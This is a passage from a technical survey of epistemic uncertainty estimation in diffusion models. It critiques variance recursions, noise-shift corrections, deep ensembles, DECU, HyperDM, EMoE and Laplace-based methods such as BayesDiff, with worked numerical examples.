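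In the one-dimensional example, the new variance at each step is β_t² ᾱ_{t−1} τ². The later factors a_j² multiply it by 1/ᾱ_{t−1}, which leaves β_t² τ². The total is

τ² Σ β_t² ≈ 0.134 τ²

This is less than a seventh of the correct value, and a 90 per cent interval based on it would contain m about 45 per cent of the time. The two simplifications partly offset each other, as the results for each combination show:

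| Denoiser's response to a changed state | Weight error | Variance of the output |
|---|---|---|
| Included | Same at every step | 1.00 τ² |
| Included | New draw at every step | 0.002 τ² |
| Left out | Same at every step | 101 τ² |
| Left out | New draw at every step | 0.134 τ² |

The offset depends on the noise levels at which the weight error acts. An error in m has little effect on the denoiser at high noise, where x_t contains almost no trace of the clean output. Suppose instead that the model's noise prediction is wrong by the same amount κ at every level, where κ has variance k². For the same N(m,1) output, the correct epistemic variance is about 10k², but the recursion gives about 470k². This is because the recursion multiplies the variance by a_t² at every step. Variance that enters at the first reverse step is therefore multiplied by about 24,000 by the time it reaches the output,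 although the real sampler shrinks it almost to nothing. The recursion's estimate can thus be much too low or much too high, depending on the kind of error.

Gupta and colleagues defend dropping the cross-covariance in three ways, one of which is a proof that the term can never exceed a limit set by the two variances they keep. This limit applies to a single step, so the omitted terms can still add up to a large total over many steps. If 1,000 identical errors are added together, the variance of their sum is a million times that of one error, but a calculation without cross terms gives only a thousand times.

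They also argue that the term becomes negligible as training data accumulate and the plausible weights become more similar. But the variance they keep shrinks at the same rate, as they note in their appendix. Halving Σ_θ halves both, so the ratio between them stays the same.

Their measurements are better evidence. To estimate the missing term in small diffusion models of artificial time series, they fixed all the sampler noise and reran the sampler with each of 128 randomly drawn sets of weights. Over 80 runs, restoring the term changed the uncertainty score by an average of 0.003 per cent for simple sine waves and 0.005 per cent for waves of rising frequency, and always by less than 0.03 per cent.

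The same check in the one-dimensional example would raise the score from 0.134τ² to about 18τ². The trained networks must therefore behave very differently from the example, possibly because different weights matter at different noise levels, which would make the errors at successive steps nearly unrelated. These networks have fewer than 75,000 weights and generate at most 80 numbers, so it is unclear whether a large image model would do the same. A model trained without images of metal implants could well be wrong about them at many noise levels at once. The check also keeps the factor a_t² in both versions of the score, so it does not test the effect of leaving out the denoiser's response.

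The score can still rank samples well. If the recursion gives 0.134 times the correct variance for every sample, then samples with true variances of 0.01 and 0.04 get scores of 0.0013 and 0.0054. The order is still right, so an AUROC would not change. Gupta and colleagues use the score to rank samples by adding up the variances over all dimensions, and they keep the samples with the lowest totals.

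The recursion can rank samples in the wrong order when the factor between its score and the true variance differs from sample to sample. Suppose one sample has a true variance of 1 from an error in m, and another has a true variance of 0.1 from an equal error at all noise levels. The recursion gives them scores of about 0.13 and 4.7, so the sample with the lower true variance appears far more uncertain. How often this happens has to be measured, and good filtering results on one dataset do not rule it out on another. The square root of the score is not a reliable error bar unless it has been checked against real errors.

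### Denoiser error as extra noise in molecules

Molecules are a demanding test of accumulated error, because moving an atom slightly can break a chemical bond rule. Wan, Qu and Liu (2026), in *Uncertainty-Calibrated Diffusion for Reliable 3D Molecular Graph Generation*, argue that errors in the denoiser act like extra sampler noise and spread the atoms too widely. They model the denoiser's output as its usual prediction plus a Gaussian error of variance ω_t², drawn independently at each step. Their first proposition follows directly. If the sampler adds noise of variance σ_t², the total variance of the step is

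σ_t² + b_t² ω_t²

They call this variance inflation. To measure its overall effect, they compute the KL divergence between the whole paths of the inflated and intended samplers. In d dimensions, this is the sum over all steps of (d/2)(r_t − ln(1 + r_t)), where r_t is the extra variance divided by σ_t².

A molecule of 29 atoms has 87 coordinates. If the denoiser error inflates the variance of each of 1,000 steps by 1 per cent, the divergence between the paths is about 2.2 nats. But if each coordinate had the Gaussian output of the earlier example, its final variance would rise only from 1 to 1.01, and the divergence between the outputs would be about 0.002 nats. The path figure is a thousand times larger because it counts disturbances that later steps remove. Wan and colleagues recognize that the path divergence alone does not determine the error in the final sample, and they also bound that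 sample's deviation. Those bounds depend on how much each step shrinks or enlarges an error, which they assume to lie within limits but do not measure.

One direct test of whether errors accumulate is to add noise to real molecules up to some level t, have the model denoise them from there, and check the results. Quality falls steadily as t increases, even though each run starts from a correct state. Errors therefore build up along the path, but the test does not show that they behave like independent noise, because a fixed error in the weights or too coarse a sequence of steps could produce the same decline.

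The independence assumption is the theory's weak point. An ordinary sampler uses one fixed network that makes the same prediction whenever it receives the same state, so its errors vary along a path only because the state varies. The errors may therefore look partly random, but the one-dimensional example shows how much a persistent component can matter. Wan and colleagues also use "epistemic" broadly, to include the effect of noisy training data.

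One correction for denoiser error reduces the noise that the sampler adds. At each reverse step, the sampler runs the denoiser ten times with dropout, estimates the error variance from the spread of the predictions, and scales down the fresh noise to compensate. To keep the total variance of a step at σ_t², for example, the fresh noise would need a variance of σ_t² − b_t²ω_t², where b_t²ω_t² is the variance contributed by the denoiser error. This works only while the sampler adds more noise than the denoiser error does, so it doesn't work with DDIM, which adds no fresh noise.

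The method was applied to three existing molecule generators without changing their training objectives. QM9 contains about 130,000 small organic molecules, and GEOM-Drugs contains larger ones. A molecule counts as stable if every atom has the right number of bonds. Each cell gives the percentage of stable molecules before and after the correction.

| Generator | Stable (QM9) | Valid (QM9) | Valid and unique (QM9) | Valid (GEOM-Drugs) |
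|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDM | 82.0 → 87.2 | 91.9 → 94.3 | 90.7 → 92.9 | 92.6 → 95.7 |
| GeoLDM | 89.4 → 91.4 | 93.8 → 95.7 | 92.7 → 93.1 | 99.3 → 99.5 |
| RADM | 87.3 → 88.4 | 94.1 → 96.4 | 91.7 → 91.8 | 99.3 → 99.4 |

They also tested RADM on generating molecules with a given chemical property. The correction slightly reduced the error on all six properties. For the energy gap between two electron orbitals, the average error fell from 458 to 439 millielectronvolts, while the property predictor itself has an error of 64 millielectronvolts on real molecules.

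Validity improves consistently, but the reason is less certain. Adding less noise makes samples more typical whether or not the denoiser is uncertain. On QM9, the share of unique molecules among RADM's valid ones fell from 97.4 to 95.2 per cent (the last column divided by the one before it), and GeoLDM's also fell. On GEOM-Drugs, corrected RADM gives 89.2 per cent of atoms the right number of bonds, compared with 86.5 per cent in the real data. A sampler that only removed excess variance should approach the real figure without exceeding it. The improvement therefore seems to come partly from reduced variety, as it does with strong guidance.

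The choice of uncertainty estimate matters. In Wan and colleagues' experiments, dropout raised EDM's share of stable molecules from 82.0 to 87.2 per cent, while a Laplace approximation on the last layer raised it only to 82.9. The number of dropout runs matters less, since three give 86.7 per cent and thirty give 87.4. They did not test a sampler that reduces the noise by a fixed amount, which would show how much the uncertainty estimate contributes.

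### When states are noisier than the step expects

If errors do act like extra noise, the intermediate states should contain more noise than the schedule says. Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Noise Shift for Denoising Generative Models via Noise Awareness Guidance*, call this mismatch noise shift. In their simplest case, a state is a mixture (1 − t)x_0 + tε, with t = 0 for a clean image and t = 1 for pure noise. An independent error with standard deviation s raises the noise from t to

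t′ = √(t² + s²)

With s = 0.1, a state that should be at 0.5 is really at about 0.51, which hardly matters. A state that should be at 0.1 is at 0.14, so it has 40 per cent more noise than the denoiser expects. (The formula ignores the change in the weight on the clean image, so it is only a rough guide.)

A state with the wrong amount of noise is out of distribution even if the condition is familiar. The sampler also applies coefficients meant for a different amount of noise.

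Zhong and colleagues looked for the shift by training a separate network to estimate how much noise an image contains. They tested it on 5,000 states from a flow-based image generator, SiT-XL/2, and on real images with noise added. The estimates centre on the correct level for real images but tend towards higher noise for generated states. The shift grows until signal and noise are about equal, then stays roughly level. The estimator is less accurate when little noise remains, so the comparison with real images is more reliable there than the raw estimates.

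Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the SNR-t Bias of Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, found the same tendency without a separate estimator. A trained denoiser made larger noise predictions when they gave it states that were too noisy for the stated level, and smaller ones when the states were not noisy enough. During generation, the predictions were on average larger than for real images with the correct amount of noise added, at every level they tested, so they conclude that the generated states are too noisy. They regard the larger predictions as a source of further error. But a larger prediction also makes the sampler subtract more noise, and in the one-dimensional example this shrinks a state error.

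Zhong and colleagues correct the shift with a version of classifier-free guidance that uses the noise level in place of the condition. This pulls the state back towards the expected noise level. On ImageNet, the correction lowers SiT-XL/2's FID from 8.61 to 2.26 without ordinary guidance, and from 2.06 to 1.72 with it. For the diffusion model DiT-XL/2, FID falls from 9.62 to 2.59 without ordinary guidance, and from 2.27 to 2.14 with it.

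These are large gains without ordinary guidance. In DiT-XL/2 without ordinary guidance, the correction raises precision, the share of generated images that resemble real ones, from 0.67 to 0.79, but lowers recall, the share of real images that the generator covers, from 0.67 to 0.60. Ordinary guidance also raises precision and lowers recall, so noise shift may not account for all of the gains. However, the estimated shift does become smaller with the correction, and recall rises in both models when Zhong and colleagues combine the correction with ordinary guidance.

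The size of the problem also varies between models. *Few-Step Diffusion Sampling Through Instance-Aware Discretizations* (2026) adjusts the states and times during sampling to reduce the mismatch with training. This helps much more with older noise schedules than with the text-to-image model FLUX.1-dev, where it makes little difference or does harm as the number of steps increases.

Noise shift is therefore a poor measure of epistemic uncertainty about a condition. Large steps can cause it even if the denoiser is perfect, and it appears in ordinary image generation, where the conditions are familiar. A model can also be seriously wrong without any shift. In the one-dimensional example, a model that puts the mean at m + δ generates states with exactly the noise level the schedule specifies at every step, but its output is still wrong by δ.

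## Comparing several trained models

A second model, trained on the same data from a different random start, can reveal an error like δ. It may predict a different mean, and the gap between the two predictions is evidence that the data did not determine the mean. Deep ensembles are based on this idea. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) defines a deep ensemble as several models with the same architecture and training data but different random seeds.

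The case for ensembles is strong. Suppose several models fit the training data equally well but give different mean outputs for one condition. At most one of those means can be right, and the training data give no reason to prefer it. The size of the disagreement is informative too. Write μ_m for the mean output of model m, μ̄ for the average of these means, and μ* for the true mean. Then

average of (μ_m − μ*)² = (μ̄ − μ*)² + average of (μ_m − μ̄)²

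The last term is the epistemic variance, and computing it doesn't require knowing the true value. The other term on the right cannot be negative, so the models' average squared error is at least as large as this variance. If three models predict 4, 5 and 6, their average squared error is at least 0.67, whatever the true value is.

The term (μ̄ − μ*)² is the error that the models share, which comparing them cannot reveal. If they predict 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1 and the truth is 8, the disagreement is about 0.007 and the average squared error is about 9. Small disagreement is therefore weak evidence that the models are accurate unless shared errors are rare, although large disagreement does prove that there is error.

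### Where the differences come from, and what they cost

A large network can reach nearly the same training loss with many different sets of weights. Training starts from random weights and improves them in small steps, so the set it reaches depends on the starting weights, the order of the examples, and, in diffusion training, the randomly drawn noise levels and noise. The differences between these sets matter most for conditions absent from the training data, because the loss does not directly constrain the output there.

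*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, calls deep ensembles the de facto gold standard, but adds that their advantage narrows once the individual members are well calibrated. Ensembles of diffusion models are hard to train because each member requires so much computation. One class-conditional image model takes 35 days to train on a V100 graphics processor, so five would take 175 days. For a text-to-image model, Berry and colleagues estimate about 150,000 processor-hours, or $600,000, per member. Wan and colleagues call training several large diffusion networks prohibitively expensive, so they use dropout instead. Ensembles also require more computation during generation. The three-model baseline in *Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation* needs three complete runs for every condition.

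### DECU: five members that share most of their weights

Berry, Brando and Meger (2024), in *Shedding Light on Large Generative Networks*, avoided most of this computation with a method called DECU. They believed it was the first to estimate epistemic uncertainty in conditional image diffusion. All five members of the ensemble share a pretrained autoencoder, which compresses each image to a 64 × 64 × 3 array called a latent, and a pretrained denoiser. Both stay frozen. For each member, the researchers trained only the layer that turns a class label into a vector for the denoiser. This layer has 512,000 of the model's 456 million parameters, and training it alone cut the training time per member by 87 per cent. The members start from different random weights and are trained on different subsets of the data.

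To generate images, DECU draws one starting noise and has a randomly chosen ensemble member run the reverse steps down to a branching step b. All five members then continue separately from the same state. With b = 1000 they run separately from the start, while with a small b they separate only once the image is nearly finished.

In a DDPM-style sampler, each member's next reverse step is a Gaussian p_i. Mutual information between that step and the choice of member has no simple formula, but distances between pairs of Gaussians do, and DECU combines them into an estimate:

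Î = −(1/M) Σ_i ln[(1/M) Σ_j exp(−D(p_i ‖ p_j))]

M is the number of members and D is a distance. If all the members agree, every D is zero and so is the estimate. If they are all far apart, only the terms with i = j contribute and the estimate approaches ln M, or 1.609 for five members. Between these extremes, the estimate depends on the choice of distance. For the earlier pair N(1,1) and N(3,1), whose true mutual information is about 0.34, the KL divergence gives 0.57 and the Bhattacharyya distance, another common choice, gives 0.22.

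DECU can use neither distance because it samples with DDIM, whose steps have zero variance, leaving both distances undefined. It instead uses the squared distance between the predicted means. The resulting score is a reasonable measure of disagreement but not a real estimate of mutual information. Two deterministic predictions that differ at all are perfectly distinguishable, so the true mutual information would be ln M however small the gap. The score also depends on the scale of the latents. For two members whose predictions are a squared distance of 0.1 apart, the score is 0.05, and doubling every value in the latents raises it to 0.18.

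The score also saturates when members differ only slightly. A latent has 12,288 numbers, and if every pair of members differs by 0.02 in each number, the squared distance is 4.9 and the score is 1.58, close to its upper limit. The members drift apart after branching, so Berry and colleagues measure the score immediately after the branch.

The DECU experiments used ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes, with some classes made scarce. Each ensemble member trained on one image per class for 100 classes, ten per class for another 100, and 100 per class for a third 100. The remaining 700 classes each kept all of their roughly 1,300 images. Each class's uncertainty score came from branching at b = 5, the last DDIM step, and averaging over eight starting noises. The average score fell as the number of training images per class rose, and scores in the larger classes clustered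 closer to zero.

Finished images show the same trend. With b = 1000, the average structural similarity between members' images (1 means identical) was 0.36 for classes with one training image, 0.37 with ten, 0.41 with 100 and 0.51 with the full set. The standard deviations were about 0.1, so the groups overlap considerably, and the first two are practically the same. With b = 250, the similarity was at least 0.92 in every group, because the shared early steps had already determined most of the image.

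Two details of the experiment weaken the result. Each member trained on its own random sample of images from the scarce classes, so in a one-image class the five members almost certainly trained on five different pictures. This could make their outputs differ in a way that wouldn't occur in a normal ensemble, where every member's data has the same gap. Also, for a red shank, a bird from the well-covered classes, the map of pixel uncertainty highlighted different birds that the members could have generated. That looks more like an ambiguous label than a lack of knowledge.

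### HyperDM: one network that writes the weights of many

HyperDM, which Chan and colleagues also published in 2024, trains no separate members. It uses a hypernetwork, a network whose output is the weights of another network. The hypernetwork h takes eight random numbers z and produces a complete set of weights for a conditional diffusion model. Each training step draws a new z, puts the resulting weights into the denoiser s, and measures the usual error

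‖ε − s(x_t, t, c; h(z))‖²

Training adjusts only the hypernetwork. Afterwards, each new z yields another working denoiser at almost no cost.

To make uncertainty maps, one draws M sets of weights, generates N samples with each, and splits the variance at every pixel. The variance of the M sample means gives the epistemic map, and the variance among each set's N samples, averaged over the M sets, gives the aleatoric map.

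Chan and colleagues argue that the generated weights will not collapse to a single setting, because many settings predict equally well. But the loss does not prevent collapse, since a hypernetwork that ignored z and always produced the same good set of weights would do just as well. Training therefore does not guarantee the right amount of spread, so the spread needs to be tested.

The first test has a known answer because the output is sin(c) plus noise of known variance. The aleatoric estimates were close to the true values, at 0.02, 0.05, 0.21 and 0.64 for noise variances of 0.01, 0.04, 0.16 and 0.64. The epistemic estimate fell with more data, as it should, from 0.00019 with 100 training examples to 0.0000018 with 800.

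The size of HyperDM's epistemic estimate is less convincing. The paper also reports the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures how far the predicted distribution lies from the actual answers, in the units of the output. A perfect model would score about 0.056 at this noise level. With 100 examples, HyperDM scored 0.23, about four times as much, yet its ten sets of weights typically differed by only about 0.014 (the square root of 0.00019), so they were all badly wrong in much the same way. A Bayesian neural network, which learns a distribution for every weight, had a similar CRPS of 0.20 but a typical disagreement of 0.30, much more in line with its error. With 800 examples, HyperDM was clearly more accurate, scoring 0.07 against the Bayesian network's 0.13.

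The larger tests compare HyperDM with dropout and an ensemble on the lung scans described earlier and on weather data. The weather data are 1,240 maps of January surface temperatures, and the task is to predict the map six hours ahead. All three methods used ten sets of weights and 100 samples from each. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) measures the accuracy of the average prediction in decibels. Higher PSNR and lower CRPS are better.

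| Method | Training time, CT (minutes) | PSNR, CT | CRPS, CT | PSNR, weather | CRPS, weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 47 | 30.25 | 0.023 | 31.34 | 0.034 |
| Ten-member ensemble | 441 | 34.95 | 0.010 | 32.83 | 0.013 |
| HyperDM | 49 | 35.16 | 0.010 | 33.15 | 0.012 |

HyperDM matches the ensemble's accuracy in about a ninth of the training time, though on the scans the ensemble has slightly higher structural similarity (0.89 against 0.87). Dropout trains just as quickly but is much less accurate, probably because switching off 30 per cent of the units damages the predictions.

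These figures are for predictions on familiar conditions. To test out-of-distribution conditions, Chan and colleagues altered one scan and one weather map. In the scan, the epistemic maps from HyperDM and the ensemble highlighted the metal implants, but the dropout map did not. In the weather map, they inserted a hot spot over north-eastern Canada. HyperDM isolated it more clearly than the ensemble did, while dropout highlighted the central United States instead. These results are encouraging, but they come from inspecting two images by eye, with no count of missed cases or false alarms.

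With two or four weight sets, the epistemic map was too low around the hot spot and too high elsewhere, and it improved with eight and sixteen. A variance estimated from four Gaussian values has a typical error of about 80 per cent, compared with 37 per cent for sixteen. Using more sets only adds generation time for HyperDM, while an ordinary ensemble would have to train more members.

It is less clear that HyperDM can scale. The hypernetwork's last layer needs an output for each weight of the diffusion model. Even with only 64 units feeding it, a fully connected last layer would need about 29 billion parameters to produce the 456 million weights of the ImageNet model. Chan and colleagues acknowledge the problem and point to more efficient ways of generating weights.

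### EMoE: disagreement between ready-made experts

EMoE, the text-to-image method from 2025, requires no training. It uses a mixture-of-experts model, in which some layers exist in several versions, called experts, and a router normally blends the outputs of the most relevant ones. Berry and colleagues instead keep the experts' outputs separate at the first cross-attention layer, where the prompt enters the network. This creates the four fixed-noise paths described earlier, and later layers blend their experts as usual within each path. Each path produces 81,920 numbers at the middle of the network. The score is the variance of each number across the four paths, averaged over all 81,920 numbers.

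All this happens within the first denoising step, when the state is still noise and the prompt is the only information about the picture. A system can therefore reject a prompt before generating an image. Scoring the prompt and then generating one image takes 4.5 seconds on average, compared with 3.6 seconds for ordinary generation.

On familiar prompts, uncertainty predicts how well an image matches its prompt, but only weakly. Berry and colleagues sorted 40,000 English captions into quarters by uncertainty and measured the match with the CLIP score, which uses a separate model to compare images and text. From the most certain quarter to the least, the average scores were 31.58, 31.55, 31.41 and 31.22, a drop of about 1 per cent. They describe the largest step between neighbouring quarters as a very large effect, but they divide it by a spread of only 0.16 points, which seems too small to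 be the variation between individual prompts.

The Finnish test changes the condition much more. Machine-translating 10,000 captions into Finnish lowered the average CLIP score from 31.39 to 16.41, so the model had largely lost their meaning. The uncertainty score separated Finnish prompts from English ones with an AUROC of 0.739. Across 25 languages, average uncertainty and average CLIP score had a correlation of −0.79. A correlation between averages is easier to achieve than a correct ranking of single prompts, but it suggests that the uncertainty score tracks how well the model has learned a language.

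Some Finnish prompts contained the word "pizza", which is the same in English. Of these, 47 per cent fell in the quarter with the lowest uncertainty, compared with 22 per cent of the English pizza prompts. Berry and colleagues interpret this as the score reflecting a familiar word, and the Finnish pizza prompts often produced images that matched the prompt better than those from random Finnish prompts. But the low uncertainty could also be misleading, because the four experts' outputs may agree on the pizza while all of them omit the rest of the prompt.

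### Whether experts can stand in for a weight posterior

A weight posterior describes the weights that remain plausible for one task, given one set of training data. EMoE's four experts are public models that different people tuned for different purposes. One specialises in realistic photographs, another in anime, and the other two in fantasy and dreamlike art. They may disagree about a teddy bear because one tends to produce photographs and another cartoons, even if all four have learned what a teddy bear looks like. More training data would not remove that disagreement, so it isn't epistemic in the usual sense. Berry and colleagues acknowledge that the experts are not posterior samples and that the Bayesian argument is only motivation.

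The differences in style would do little harm if they were equally large for every prompt, because adding a constant to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. They would change the ranking if, for example, portraits divided the experts more than landscapes. To check this, Berry and colleagues repeated the English test with four successive versions of Stable Diffusion, which do not differ in role in this way. The score remained informative, so style is not the whole explanation. But the successive versions share much of their training, and so probably many of their mistakes. EMoE's score is better supported as a way to rank prompts than as a measure of how much the model does not know.

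### How later comparisons rank the methods of 2024

DECU performs poorly in the EMoE experiments. Its AUROC for Finnish prompts is 0.571, barely above the 0.543 obtained from the router's uncertainty over which experts to use, and its scores don't vary consistently with CLIP score on English prompts. The comparison seems to apply DECU's kind of score, disagreement in the sampler's latent, to a text-to-image model, so it tests the score more than it tests DECU's method of training ensemble members. DECU and EMoE also come from the same research group.

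HyperDM has no comparable number. Gupta and colleagues criticise it for requiring extra computation and for mixing variation in the weights with sampler noise, and they say that ensembles and hypernetworks often gain variety but lose accuracy. But their results table compares their method only with *BayesDiff* and a last-layer Laplace approximation. The criticism about sampler noise is partly fair, because even 100 samples per set of weights leave some of the leakage described earlier.

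The evidence for full ensembles over dropout is more consistent, though the margin varies. In *HybridFlow* (2025), which adds uncertainty estimates to a flow-based model of ice sheets, a five-member ensemble had slightly lower error and better calibration than dropout. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods with diffusion models of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Dropout worsened the FID, where lower is better, from 4.83 to 5.85 at best, while averaging five separately trained models gave 4.98. None of these studies measures how well the disagreement detects unfamiliar conditions.

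### When all the members make the same mistake

Separately trained diffusion models seem especially likely to produce similar images. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*, trained models with different architectures and procedures on the same images. Given the same starting noise and a deterministic sampler, the models produced nearly identical pictures. *The Journey, Not the Destination* (2023) found the same for separately trained CIFAR-10 models and for versions of Stable Diffusion.

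Agreement alone doesn't show that the models have learned the true distribution. Zhang and colleagues also found strong agreement when the training set was so small that the models memorised it and could produce nothing new. As the training set grew, agreement first fell and then recovered as the models began to generate new images. An ensemble trained on very little data can therefore look more certain than one trained on an intermediate amount.

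This follows from the training loss. For a finite training set, the ideal denoiser predicts a weighted average of the training images, with more weight on those more likely to have produced the noisy state. Gaussian noise can turn any training image into any noisy state, so the training set determines the ideal prediction at every state. Any two networks that minimise the loss perfectly must therefore agree, even on whatever is missing from the data. In a conditional model, this holds for every condition in the training set. If DECU's five members had all been trained on the same single picture of a class, they might well have learned to reproduce it and agreed closely, despite having almost no information about the class.

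The training loss does not determine a network's output for a condition outside the training set, so ensemble members can disagree more there. That output depends on the network's architecture, training and starting weights, but the members of an ordinary ensemble differ only in their starting weights and some of the randomness of training. They may therefore all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports that, in networks that make predictions on graphs, members continued to agree under a shift in the inputs while their errors grew. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), on networks that replace engineering simulations, also warns of this problem when members are highly correlated. Neither paper studies diffusion models, but HyperDM's result with 100 examples looks much the same.

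Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, show that error shared by all members of an ensemble can appear as aleatoric uncertainty. They trained an ensemble of networks, each predicting a mean and a noise variance, on a curve that oscillates rapidly in a region with almost no noise. All the networks smoothed over the oscillations, so the epistemic estimate stayed low there. The resulting errors were fitted as noise, which raised the aleatoric estimate. A user would wrongly conclude that the task was ambiguous and that more data would not help, even though the model needed more data.

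Jiménez and colleagues make a second objection. Training models on one dataset from different random starts shows how much the result depends on the training procedure, but not how much it would change with a different sample of data, which is also part of epistemic uncertainty. The models in a medical ensemble trained on 1,000 scans might agree closely even if training on another 1,000 scans would have changed all of their outputs.

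Diffusion ensembles appear to disagree little on familiar data, and the identity at the start of this section gives a rough estimate of how much. Averaging the members' predictions lowers a squared-error loss by exactly their disagreement. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Razafindralambo and colleagues, averaging five models lowered the loss from 0.0284 to 0.0280. This drop of just over 1 per cent is no larger than the variation between repeated measurements. Much of the remaining loss is noise that no denoiser could predict, and we cannot tell from the loss alone how much is error that the models share.

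Making ensemble members more different can worsen the images each one generates. Diffusion networks usually start with an output layer close to zero, so all members begin with nearly the same prediction. When Razafindralambo and colleagues started that layer at a normal scale, the members' predictions became slightly more varied, but the average FID of a single model worsened from 4.79 to 5.07. Leaving two of the ten classes out of each member's training data raised it to 9.65. Training members on different data can prevent some shared errors, because a member trained on scans with metal implants may predict something different from one trained without them. Dividing up the data will not help if none of the hospitals that supplied it has ever scanned a patient with an implant.

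## Putting a probability distribution on one model's weights

Most people who use a large diffusion model cannot afford to train several, and many did not train the one they use. A cheaper approach is to start with one trained model and estimate how far its weights could change while it still fits the training data well. The more these changes alter an output, the less the training data determined that output.

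This method can be applied after training to any model if its weights and some of its training data are available, and it need not change the outputs that users receive. Jazbec and colleagues ran all their experiments, on models of up to about 500 million weights, on a single graphics processor. The drawback is that the method gives almost no probability to weights far from the trained ones, including those that a second training run might reach.

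### The Laplace approximation step by step

The usual way to build a weight posterior for a finished network is the Laplace approximation. It begins with the training loss, which for a denoiser is

L(θ) = Σ_i ‖ε_i − ε_θ(x_i)‖² / (2σ²) + (λ/2)‖θ‖²

Here x_i is a noisy state together with its noise level and condition, ε_i is the noise in that state, σ² is the assumed variance of the prediction errors, and λ sets a penalty on large weights. If the errors are Gaussian and each weight had a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/λ before training, Bayes' rule implies that the probability of θ after training is proportional to exp(−L(θ)). The trained weights θ̂ minimise the loss, so they are the most probable.

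Nobody can evaluate exp(−L) for every setting of millions of weights, so the next step replaces the loss near θ̂ with a quadratic bowl. The slope is zero at the minimum, which leaves

L(θ) ≈ L(θ̂) + ½ (θ − θ̂)ᵀ H (θ − θ̂)

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The exponential of minus a quadratic is a Gaussian, here with mean θ̂ and covariance H⁻¹. A weight gets a small variance if changing it raises the loss steeply, and a large variance if changing it hardly matters.

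The exact Hessian causes trouble because a network's loss can curve downwards in some directions, which would give a negative variance. Most methods therefore use the Gauss–Newton matrix

G = (1/σ²) Σ_i J_iᵀ J_i

where J_i is the Jacobian of the denoiser's prediction with respect to its weights for example i. This leaves out the second derivatives of the network itself. The exact Hessian multiplies those by the prediction errors, so they matter little if the errors are small or tend to cancel. G never curves downwards, but it can be flat in directions that the training data do not constrain, and a flat direction would have infinite variance. Adding a damping term prevents this:

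Σ_θ = (G + λI)⁻¹

The damping term comes from the penalty in the loss, although in practice researchers often just choose a value for it.

Suppose the last layer of a denoiser computes w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ from two features supplied by earlier layers, and that f₁ = 1 and f₂ = 0 in all 100 training examples. With σ = 1 and λ = 1, training reduces the variance of w₁ to 1/101, or about 0.01. The variance of w₂ stays at its original value of 1 because w₂ had no effect on the output for any training example. The variance of the prediction is therefore about 0.01 for a new input with the same features, but about 1.01 for an input with f₁ = f₂ = 1. A metal implant would raise the variance in the same way if it activated a feature that was zero throughout training.

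The damping λ alone sets the variance for the unfamiliar input. Lowering λ to 0.01 would raise that variance to about 100 and leave the variance for the familiar input almost unchanged. So the user's choice of λ largely determines the size of the estimate where the training data provide no information.

Diffusion models have another problem with scale, because one training image can produce any number of noisy states, whereas ordinary regression has a fixed number of examples. If G sums over a thousand noise draws per image instead of one, it becomes about a thousand times larger and the posterior much narrower, although the model has seen no new images. Jazbec and colleagues compute the curvature from 1 or 2 per cent of the training images and fix both σ and λ at 1. A Laplace score computed this way may still rank samples well, but its absolute size depends partly on conventions like these.

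### Why most methods treat only the last layer

ADM, one of the ImageNet models tested, has about 421 million weights. A full covariance matrix for them would have about 1.8 × 10¹⁷ entries, far too many to store. The last layer has only about 14,000 weights. It is also usually linear, so a Gaussian distribution over its weights gives an exactly Gaussian distribution over the predicted noise at one step. Most methods therefore treat only the last layer's weights as uncertain.

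This fails if the earlier layers are wrong. In the example above, they might map an implant to the features f₁ = 1 and f₂ = 0, the same as ordinary bone. The last-layer variance would then be 0.01, and the score would not indicate a problem.

Many implementations also keep only the diagonal of the matrix, which ignores how the weights depend on one another. Suppose both features equal 1 in all 100 training examples. The data constrain the sum w₁ + w₂ but not the difference w₁ − w₂. The full calculation gives a variance of about 0.01 for a new input with features (1, 1) and 2 for one with features (1, −1), which never appeared in training. The diagonal version gives 0.02 for both, so it fails to detect an unfamiliar combination of familiar features, though it can still detect an unfamiliar feature.

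### BayesDiff and its later record

BayesDiff, which Kou and colleagues introduced in 2023, was an early attempt to carry a Laplace posterior through image generation. At each reverse step it treats the predicted noise as random. It estimates the variance of that prediction at every pixel from 100 draws of the last layer's weights, and feeds a randomly drawn prediction to the sampler. It then updates the variance of the image:

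Var(x_{t−1}) = a_t² Var(x_t) − 2 a_t b_t Cov(x_t, ε_t) + b_t² Var(ε_t) + β_t

The coefficients a_t and b_t come from the DDPM reverse step, and β_t is the variance of the fresh sampler noise. The resulting total variance includes both the sampler noise and the uncertainty about the weights. The covariance term requires about ten extra denoiser runs per step, so a faster version updates the uncertainty on only some steps and at most doubles the generation time.

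Kou and colleagues scored each image by adding up the variances of its pixels. They generated 60,000 ImageNet images and kept the 50,000 with the lowest scores. For the U-ViT model at 256 × 256 pixels, this gave an FID of 6.81, compared with 7.24 for a random selection. For ADM at 128 × 128 with DDIM, the FID fell from 8.68 to 8.48. These gains are small but larger than the random variation. The images with the highest scores mostly had cluttered backgrounds.

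They also used the variance to repair flawed images. They drew new intermediate states from the estimated Gaussian and finished the generation from there, which fixed at least about 60 per cent of the flawed samples. But any restart with new noise could fix some flawed images, so the improvement may not be due to the uncertainty estimate.

BayesDiff performed poorly in later tests. When Jazbec and colleagues repeated the filtering experiment on a smaller scale, it barely improved on random selection, and some images with obvious faults had low uncertainty scores. Gupta and colleagues found that it gave low uncertainty to the stray points between clusters in their nine-cluster model. They attribute this to BayesDiff mixing uncertainty about the weights with sampler noise, which is a fair description of the DDPM formula. But this mixing cannot explain the weak image results, because those tests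 used deterministic samplers, for which the β_t term disappears. BayesDiff also missed the stray points when Gupta and colleagues switched to DDIM.

### One set of weights for each image

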